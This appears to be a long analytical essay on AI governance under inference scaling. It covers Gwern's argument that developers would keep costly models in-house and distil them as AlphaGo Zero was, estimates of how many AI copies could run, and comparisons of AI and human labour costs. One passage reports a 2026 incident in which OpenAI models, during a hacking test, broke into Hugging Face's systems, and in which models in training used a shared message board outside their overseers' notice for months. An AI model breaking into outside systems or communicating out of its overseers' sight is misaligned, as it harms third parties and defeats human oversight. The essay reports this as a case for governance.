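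Gwern raised his objection in January 2025, a month before Ord posted the first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He was replying to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, in which Ryan Kidd expected the cost of deploying leading models to rise a thousandfold and found this somewhat reassuring. Gwern wrote that such a cost is a reason not to deploy the models at all. He argued that the developer could instead use the same chips to keep training until a better model cost only 100 times the old amount to run, then 10 times, then the same, and finally less.

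### Why a developer would keep the system in-house

The system that does an engineer's $800 of daily work for $20,000 would lose its developer $192 million if the developer sold 10,000 days of its work at the engineer's wage. Suppose the developer instead kept the results, at a cost of $200 million, and used them to train a model that does the same work for $200 a day. Each copy of the new model would earn a profit of $600 a day, so 10,000 copies would recover that cost in about 33 days. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of training on the results, which Gwern thought was small compared with the cost of producing them.

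The results make good training data because a reasoning model often tries several approaches that fail before it finds the right answer. The developer can cut out the failed attempts and train the next model on what is left. The next model then needs fewer tokens to reach the answer.

Gwern also thought that developers couldn't keep improving a model's answers just by using more compute for inference. More search helps quickly at first, but the gains soon level off, and then the developer needs a smarter model to guide the search. If search were enough, he wrote, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. Another commenter pointed out that competitors can distil a released model by copying its behaviour, which gives the developer another reason to keep it private.

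### How AlphaGo Zero made professional play cheap

Gwern cited DeepMind's Go programs as a precedent, and Ord explains step by step how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. Researchers call the method iterated distillation and amplification. Paul Christiano independently came up with the same idea while working on AI safety.

AlphaGo Zero began as a neural network with random parameters. Given a board position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the player to move was to win. DeepMind then repeated three steps:

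1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program looked ahead, using the network to decide which moves to follow up and how good the resulting positions were. This produced better moves than the network could choose alone, at a much higher cost.
2. DeepMind trained the network on these games, bringing its move predictions closer to the moves the search had chosen and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network was weaker than the old one with search, but stronger than the old one without it.
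3. DeepMind put the improved network back into the search. Better first guesses made the search stronger too, so the next 25,000 games were better training data.

Over 29 million games, that comes to about 1,160 rounds. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the standard formula for Go ratings, the network alone would win only about one game in 210,000 against the same network with search.

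Distillation therefore let the program play at a professional level with little compute, but its best play still needed the compute-intensive search and was by then far beyond any human player. If AI development followed the same course, a developer would already be running a much stronger system, at great expense, by the time its human-level system cost less than a human wage.

All this happened within 40 days of training at one company. At some stage the program must have needed its search to play at a professional level, but Gwern notes that Go players never saw the half-trained versions.

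### Where the loop could break

For a language model, Ord suggests starting with something like OpenAI's GPT-4o and using long reasoning like o1's in place of the search. He questions whether the gains would last, and warns that each round could take too long or that the engineering could take years. He also thinks the method might work in some fields and not in others.

Several people who replied to Gwern made the same point. The rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. But nobody knows for sure how history might have gone differently, and in laboratory biology it can take months to check a prediction that a model made in seconds. One commenter proposed grading a summary by how easily a reader could reconstruct the book from it, but a summary could score well and still be a poor guide to the book.

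If these critics are right, Gwern's loop could make AI programmers cheap while AI trial lawyers remain expensive. That would hardly reassure safety researchers, because cheap AI programmers would speed up work on everything else.

Other replies defended deployment. Customers find weaknesses that the developer missed, including ways around a model's safeguards. They also bring the developer new problems to solve, and a successful product attracts investors. One commenter suspected that OpenAI was selling o1-pro, its most expensive reasoning model at the time, at a loss to collect data. Gwern had admitted he was mildly surprised that OpenAI released it. The release suggests that developers won't keep every expensive model private, but a limited release is compatible with most of his argument, because OpenAI could sell some of o1-pro's output and still use most of its computing power to build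 the next model.

### What outsiders would see

As Gwern describes it, outsiders see chips and electricity go in and a smarter AI come out three to six months later. If each cycle cut the running cost tenfold, a model that started at 1,000 times the old cost would match the old cost after three cycles, or 9 to 18 months. The $20,000-a-day system would cost less than the engineer after two cycles, or 6 to 12 months. That could be long enough for much of the early burst of safety progress that Bostrom hopes for, but only the developer's staff would know the period had begun.

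The law might not reveal it either. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inference used during training counts towards the total, so a model built this way would probably pass that threshold. But Ord says the oversight starts only when the developer puts the model on the European market. He expects regulators to pay less attention in the meantime and the shock to be more abrupt when the model comes out. Officials also couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up, so they wouldn't know whether they needed emergency measures.

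Companies have since become somewhat more open. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover models used only internally if Anthropic decides that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. But Anthropic chooses what to redact, and outsiders review the reports only under narrow conditions. The interval between reports is also about as long as one of Gwern's cycles, so a developer could build a model, use it to train a successor and retire it before the next report.

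### Benchmarks, revenue and serious meetings

Byrnes expects that while a human-level system runs only on its developer's own chips, the company will use it to beat benchmarks, do scientific research and make money, and will hold many serious meetings, some with government officials. He thinks by far the most likely outcome is that none of this will appreciably affect what comes afterwards.

He thinks that to succeed, the company would have to make the world resilient to dangerous AIs that other people build later, which would be extremely hard even with millions of copies that do what their developer intends. The developer of an expensive system might have only thousands. Even if it made its own system perfectly safe, a careless competitor could release a dangerous one a few months later.

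Byrnes's opponents in that exchange expected the system itself to change people's minds. They argued that political leaders who aren't experts may not worry about an AI below human level but would recognise a human-level one as dangerous. Governments might then restrict further development at that point, perhaps internationally. The opponents conceded that the system might instead show other companies a profitable path and lead them to speed up.

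Anthropic had once hoped for something similar. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels that would require stronger safeguards, and the company expected that reaching one would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. In February 2026, it conceded that this had mostly not happened (Anthropic, 2026). It often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a level. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and Anthropic no longer expected action to follow naturally as AI became more capable.

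An accident in the summer of 2026 had more effect. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as the details came out.

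OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. A few weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the incident.

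In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Byrnes could reasonably take that as support, since the warnings came while the company was using AI agents heavily.

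These events suggest that people respond more to an AI visibly misbehaving than to evidence of what it can do. This weakens the case for Ord's idea of a demonstration at the United Nations, which would mainly show ability. A system kept inside the laboratory might misbehave just as badly, but outsiders would learn of it only if the developer told them or the damage spread.

Governments have also responded. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, and a White House accord that encourages companies to work with outside evaluators. As described there, neither measure would stop a developer from distilling an expensive system into a cheap one.

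A ban on training that covered distillation would keep the running cost high until someone found savings that needed no retraining, or until chips became much cheaper. Byrnes had objected that a training ban would leave a developer free to run the system it already had. This objection is weaker when the system is expensive, because distilling it into a cheaper one is itself a form of training. A ban only on training more powerful models would leave Gwern's loop mostly intact.

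### Promises to delay

Byrnes's opponents also pointed to companies' published commitments to delay a model if they couldn't make it safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy included one, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that less responsible companies could take the lead if it stopped while others continued. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also note that the commitment had always been conditional, since a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them. Others had taken the policy more literally, and one commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment.

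In November 2026 Anthropic made a smaller promise, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. If the promise rules out producing training data for a successor, the wait would lengthen one of Gwern's three-to-six-month cycles by 8 to 15%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

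Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are wholly inadequate. He supposes that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to AI at a critical level of ability takes six more generations of models. Anthropic's waits would then add up to 84 days. The waits Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, close to the low end of the extra "year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could keep working on the next generation during the waits.

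### What the time would be for

Amodei's September essay makes the fullest case that a developer would use extra time well. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how researchers would use the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, so that others can check how the company uses the time.

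A human-level system could do some of that research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety work needs enough time at every stage of development and that automating it would help a lot. But in an expensive period, copies working on safety aren't producing training data or earning money. A developer that believes Gwern's argument will be tempted to wait until copies are cheap before assigning many of them to safety, and by then it may have a more dangerous system.

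Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, a year of experiments would be valuable. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, the LessWrong writer Raemon raised the less hopeful possibility that alignment might need 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last.

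More copies wouldn't shorten research of that kind, but faster ones could. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person might do ten years of it in one. If the first human-level system gets its ability from very long reasoning, it may work no faster than a person, in which case the expensive period would end long before the research did.

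## How many copies could run at first

The number of copies a developer could run has come up in all three arguments, with answers from a handful to several hundred million. Most of the people who estimate it do the same division:

copies = available compute ÷ compute for one human-equivalent worker

Outsiders can estimate the available compute fairly well because companies disclose some of their chip spending and electricity use. The compute needed to run one AI worker is much harder to estimate. It depends on the model's size, how many tokens it needs for a day's work, and how people define a day's work.

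### Davidson's calculation for GPT-4

Tom Davidson worked through an early example on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He wanted to know how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the chips that had trained it. He took an estimate that the training used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and assumed that it lasted 115 days:

3 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (115 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

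OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which training compute is used most efficiently with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N operations. Setting that equal to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> gives about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. Running the model takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each worker 10 tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure for all of a person's writing, speaking and thinking, and got 300,000 copies.

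Epoch AI later lowered its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If nothing else changes, the chips can do only 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, enough for 200,000 copies. At least one retelling starts from the lower figure but mistakenly still arrives at 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

GPT-4 couldn't do most professional jobs, so the GPT-4 figure only measures how many people's worth of text the chips could produce. Davidson extrapolated from it by assuming that each new generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and so takes a hundred times the compute to train but only ten times as much to produce a token. The number of copies therefore rises tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. On this reasoning, the later human-level AI arrives, the more copies there will be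 on the first day.

Davidson noted an exception in his report on takeoff. Developers might first get AI to do every task by using a huge amount of compute to run it, in which case the first AI workforce would be smaller than the human one.

### Four estimates for 2030

Byrnes's opponents in the argument about outbidding had made a more thorough count in 2024. They asked what would happen if AI stalled at about human level for several years, perhaps because governments paused development or a war over Taiwan cut off the chip supply. The effect on society would then depend heavily on how many copies the existing chips could run.

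Like Davidson, they assumed that the developer would reuse its training chips. They took the size of the training run from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which found that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. To finish that run in 100 days, the developer would need to own or rent chips that can do about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. They then used several methods to estimate how much computing power one worker would need. The table applies each method to 2030, using Davidson's 10 tokens a second wherever the method counts tokens.

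| Assumption about running costs | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Compute per token keeps the same ratio to training compute as in GPT-3 | about 10,000 |
| Compute per token stays at GPT-4's level | about 9 billion |
| One worker needs as much compute as a human brain, put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | about 23 million |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters and runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | about 26 million |

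The first method was the one its inventors liked least, because they saw no reason for the ratio to stay fixed. Its answer also depends heavily on which model supplies the ratio. Using GPT-4's ratio instead of GPT-3's raises the answer to about 70,000, or 700,000 if GPT-4 uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. The second method works only if efficiency gains fully offset the extra compute that larger models need. The third method's brain figure comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Byrnes thinks 10<sup>14</sup> is a better guess, which would raise the answer to 230 million. Chips with better memory could raise the last method's answer from 26 million to nearly 90 million.

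They concluded that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, more likely towards the top of that range. The average of all their estimates, across every year they considered, was 2.8 billion. It fell to 61 million when they removed the ten highest and ten lowest, so a few extreme estimates accounted for most of the original average.

All four methods treat the AI as if it were as efficient as a person, token for token or operation for operation. To relax this, they added a term for capability per token, which is 1 if a model gets as much done with each token as a person would and 0.001 if it needs a thousand tokens for every one of a person's. The correct formula is

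copies = available compute × capability per token ÷ compute for one worker at human efficiency

At a capability per token of 0.001, a million copies become a thousand. The printed formula multiplies the compute per worker by capability per token instead of dividing, which would turn the million into a billion. This seems to be only a notation error, because the explanation in words is right and the adjusted estimates go down. With the correct formula, 0.001 reduces the 26 million in the table's last row to 26,000.

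### Counting OpenAI's tokens

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models were already processing each day and how many people's work that amounted to. This estimate didn't depend on a training run.

It estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. The first was based on OpenAI's chips for running models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s and could do around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so those chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for business customers who connect to the models directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

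Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that METR had timed people doing, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for what took a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

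The article compared its estimate of 7 million workers with one based on the brain. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each brain, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. The article calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as many, depending on how one rounds the brain-based figure.

Even a gap of 60 or 70 needs explaining. GPT-5 needs at most 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second to keep pace with a person's thoughts, at about 8 tokens a second. That is a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. But GPT-5 can't do everything a brain can, and Epoch AI says its figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI could already perform. The first human-level system will also have to do tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do however long it ran, and nobody knows how many tokens those will take.

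### Forecasts in the millions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, gave one of the highest well-known estimates in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects a developer in 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, day and night. His calculation goes through prices:

1. The developer has tens of millions of chips, each equivalent to an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, and each costing about $1 an hour.
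2. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens. With 30 million chips, that makes about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour is the output of roughly 200 million people.
4. The developer keeps half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

At these prices, an hour of human-level thought costs 18 cents. Aschenbrenner assumes that token prices will stay roughly flat, noting that GPT-4 eventually cost less than GPT-3 did at its release. He accepts that future systems will use more tokens, but he thinks the allowance of 100 tokens a minute already covers the increase. That is true only if the AI needs no more tokens than a person, and GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times as many on METR's tasks.

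Ord's starting figure of "millions" of copies comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where it is part of a definition of powerful AI. Amodei says the number matches the computing clusters he expected by about 2027, but shows no calculation. He bases his figure of 10 to 100 times human speed on how quickly existing models read and write a page. If that speed holds, a million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, though he offered this as a way to think about the danger, not as a count.

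Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) contains the most detailed estimate. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean expects the leading company to have about 7 million H100-equivalents early that year and to use 6% of them to run 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each producing 230 tokens a second. By the end of the year, Dean expects 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, although the forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second per person, the copies would be equivalent to about 7 million people in early 2027 and 26 million by the end of the year, or 50 million if the summary is right.

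The company chose the 6% because it also needs chips for experiments, which take 35% of its compute by the end of 2027. It could run many more copies than it wants to.

Dean also shows that a developer who wants an answer urgently can run faster copies, but only by running far fewer of them and reducing total output. A thousand of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15.

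Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Davidson and OpenAI's Pachocki, give a more recent estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They conclude that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. Their supplement divides 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 per researcher to get 20 million, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, which is not true in an expensive period.

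### What counts as one worker

These estimates differ partly because they assume very different amounts of text per worker. The table converts them all to an eight-hour day.

| Measure of a day's work | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Typing without a break, 52 words a minute | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue, according to Aschenbrenner | 48,000 |
| Reading without a break, 238 words a minute | 150,000 |
| Thinking, according to Epoch AI | 240,000 |
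| Davidson's 10 tokens a second | 290,000 |
| A top researcher, according to Chan and colleagues | 500,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million |

All but the last of these estimates start from people, whose token counts are hard to define. Nobody knows how much of an engineer's thinking happens in words, or whether reading a page should count the same as writing one. The last row gives the number of tokens a model used to do the work, which is the quantity the formula uses, but it covers only one kind of work and only tasks that GPT-5 could complete.

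The estimates also treat working hours differently. A copy can work day and night, so Davidson's 300,000 copies would do as much as 900,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Epoch AI already accounts for this by dividing a full day's tokens by an eight-hour day's work, while Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers work around the clock. This difference alone can make comparisons between the estimates wrong by a factor of three.

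Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, meaning AI systems with traits such as agency and personality that might give them moral importance. He thinks compute is unlikely to limit their number. His figure can't be used as a count of AI workers, because a companion that chats with one person for a few minutes each evening could count as a digital mind while doing almost none of a professional's work.

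### If each task takes a hundred times the compute

The table applies the hundredfold increase in inference from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* to the estimates above, counted in human-equivalents.

| Estimate | As published or converted | With 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4's training chips | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million | 70,000 |
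| Dean, leading company in early 2027 | 7 million | 70,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, one leading developer | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, one developer in 2027 | 100 million | 1 million |

Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Every row except Davidson's is still well above 10,000 after the adjustment.

The hundredfold reduction may be too large for some rows. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and its tokens on METR's tasks include long reasoning, so Epoch AI's figure of 7 million already accounts for part of the increase. Aschenbrenner's figure accounts for much less of it. A hundredfold is also only an example. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. An increase that large over the models in the table would leave 700 workers in the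 second row and 10,000 in the last.

### The assumption that moves the answer most

Uncertainty about chips matters rather little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, up from about 384,000 a year earlier. Epoch started from OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts and worked out which Nvidia chips would draw that much power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the top is less than twice the bottom. Dean forecast that the leading company would average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, which also looks about right so far.

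Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers assumed a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them running models. If the total is instead the newer figure of 1.74 million and nothing else changes, the estimate would rise to 11 million workers. If every chip ran copies, it would be 25 million.

Other choices about compute have a larger effect, but not an enormous one. Byrnes would count most of the world's chips instead of one company's. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, seven to eight times OpenAI's total. A developer that used all its compute to run copies could run about 17 times as many as one that used Dean's 6%. The range for GPT-5's compute per token spans a factor of six.

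The number of tokens in a day's work varies far more. The top of GPT-5's range on METR's tasks is about 170 times Aschenbrenner's figure for an inner monologue, and a system at the edge of its ability could need even more. The $20,000-a-day engineer in the earlier example uses 50 million tokens a day, at ten times the usual price per token. If each token also takes ten times as much compute as GPT-5's, the chips that could run 7 million workers for OpenAI in 2025 could run 38,000 of these engineers. The agents that resolved the question about fluid motion used about 35 billion tokens a day. Even at GPT-5's compute per token, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would cover only about 540 such projects at once.

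There is a way to check these numbers without deciding what a token of thought is worth, because a copy's cost limits how many chips it can be using. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was paying about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.74 million would cost about $84 million a day to rent, and

copies = daily cost of all the chips ÷ daily cost of one copy

If a copy costs $20 a day, the developer can run about 4 million. At $800 a day, the same as the human engineer, it can run about 104,000, so a system that costs more than the engineer must run in fewer copies than that. The number falls to about 4,200 at $20,000 a day and about 350 at Ord's $10,000 an hour. These figures hold only if the whole cost is chip rental. If half of the $20,000 were profit margin, the chips could run twice as many copies.

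Forecasts of millions of copies therefore assume that human-level AI will be cheap. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would each cost a little over $3 a day in chip rental. More chips would raise the limit, but not to millions. Dean expects the leading company to have 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. At the same $2 an hour each, the company could run at most 900,000 copies of a system that costs as much as the engineer, or about 36,000 copies of one that costs $20,000 a day.

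## Whether the best AI costs more than the people it would replace

The $20,000-a-day system is hypothetical. The best evidence on how the costs of real systems compare with those of people comes from METR, which gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord and one of his critics have both used METR's data to estimate what leading models cost per hour of human work they replace. The critic calculates that Ord's method produces estimates 9 to 64 times too high.

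According to METR (2026), a two-hour horizon means that the AI has even odds of completing a task that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

### Ord's hourly rates

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) argued that almost nobody was asking what AI agents cost. If the cost of a task grows faster than its length, the best systems become less affordable as they improve. Ord thought this plausible because over seven years models had grown about 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens per task had grown about 100,000-fold, although efficiency gains had offset some of the increase.

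Ord calculated each model's hourly cost from a METR chart of the time horizon it reached at each budget. He divided the budget by the horizon, so a model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour. He couldn't rely on METR's total spending, because METR often keeps a model running long after extra compute has stopped helping. He calculated the hourly cost at two points on each model's curve: the sweet spot, where that cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where performance levels off. He defined saturation as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

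The table gives some of his hourly figures. The last column shows the cost near each model's limit divided by the $120 an hour that METR's chart implies for a human engineer.

| Worker | Cost per hour at a cheaper point | Cost per hour near its limit | Cost ratio near its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks | 1.0 |
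| OpenAI's o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks | 2.9 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 | 1.0 |

On these figures, o3 cost almost three times as much as an engineer for work it got wrong half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If the pattern continued, AI would first reach each new task length at an impractical price, and buyers would have to wait for the price to fall.

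The two most expensive models in the table have the least reliable prices. METR estimated their costs from those of o1, an unusually expensive model, and Ord suspected that the true figures could be several times lower. In Tremlett and Ord, he describes his finding more cautiously, as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also pointed out that the chart shows what an agent had finished by the time its spending reached each level, rather than the best each model could do on that budget. An agent told it had only $1 might work differently, and GPT-5 in particular tended to leave part of the job until its budget had nearly run out. Ord agreed that this was a good point. He had also noticed that newer models weren't always cheaper for the same work, since o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three were limited to few tokens.

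### A second reading of the same data

In a 2026 analysis that Ord had commented on in draft, the critic looked at individual runs instead of budgets. For each model, the critic took completed tasks close in length to the model's horizon, estimated the cost from the number of tokens, and divided it by the cost of a person doing the same task. The median ratio for current models was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate, and it hadn't risen as models improved.

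The critic then tested the effect of capping spending on each task at a fixed share of the human cost. With limits ranging from none at all down to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, though a few models dropped out under the tightest limits. If progress had depended on spending ever more relative to a human wage, the tight limits should have slowed it noticeably.

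The two methods give different results because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of every length and finds where the curve crosses 50%, so completing a few four-hour tasks can raise a horizon that is well under four hours. The budget on Ord's chart has to cover these longer, more expensive tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

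Dividing the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 2.5. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the budget has to cover unusually expensive successes, while the critic measured the cost of typical ones.

The 3% figure may be too low because it counts only successful runs. Models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, and customers pay for failures too. The critic found that including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but left it about the same for most other models. The test with spending limits is better evidence because it includes the cost of failures. If a buyer stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost and half the runs succeed, each success costs on average at most 1/16 of the human cost.

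Neither side has much data on long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR also estimated the human time for many of its longer tasks without timing anyone, and an error in those estimates changes both the horizon and the cost ratio. The critic had to guess how each model's tokens were divided between input and output, which have different prices.

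These problems could easily change the 3% by a factor of two or three, but are unlikely to change it by the factor of 33 needed to reach a human wage. For the tasks METR uses, the critic's figure is the better guide.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* separately objects that Ord included only models that were the best available at their release, and so missed the later fall in prices. This objection matters for how long an expensive period lasts, but the cost at release is the right number for judging whether one begins.

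### What a task costs in late 2026

Newer models have kept costs low on much harder work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. They gave five AI agents one attempt each at every problem, and the agents could search the web and write code. The table shows the results, with costs at the developers' public prices.

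| Model | Problems solved, out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 |

Astra's average attempt cost $2.33. If the expert earned the engineer's $800 a day, the cost ratio would be about 0.3% for a full day's work and 1.2% for two hours' work. Both are below the critic's 3%, and physicists who can do these calculations may well cost more than $800 a day, which would lower the ratio further.

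The strongest model was far from the most expensive. Astra used about 37 million tokens on the whole set of problems, while DeepSeek's model used over a billion and solved 22 fewer. A more capable model can cost more per token and still be cheap to run if it makes fewer false starts, so a new level of ability doesn't have to raise the cost ratio.

Costs go up when the AI has to do more of the research. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra cost an average of $26.91 per attempt, more than 11 times its average in Chandra and colleagues' study. The most expensive 5% of attempts cost over $90. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $270, roughly a third of the engineer's daily wage.

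When problems are hard enough, failed attempts can cost far more in total than successful ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave a pre-release version of Astra one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra resolved two. The other 66 attempts each reached the $300 limit and together cost almost $20,000, or about $10,000 for each conjecture resolved. Nobody knows what a human solution would have cost, but $10,000 would buy less than 13 days of the engineer's time, so the AI may still have been cheaper.

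None of these figures include the cost of finding out whether an answer is right. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure ability, describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. Adding the cost of checking gives

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ probability of success

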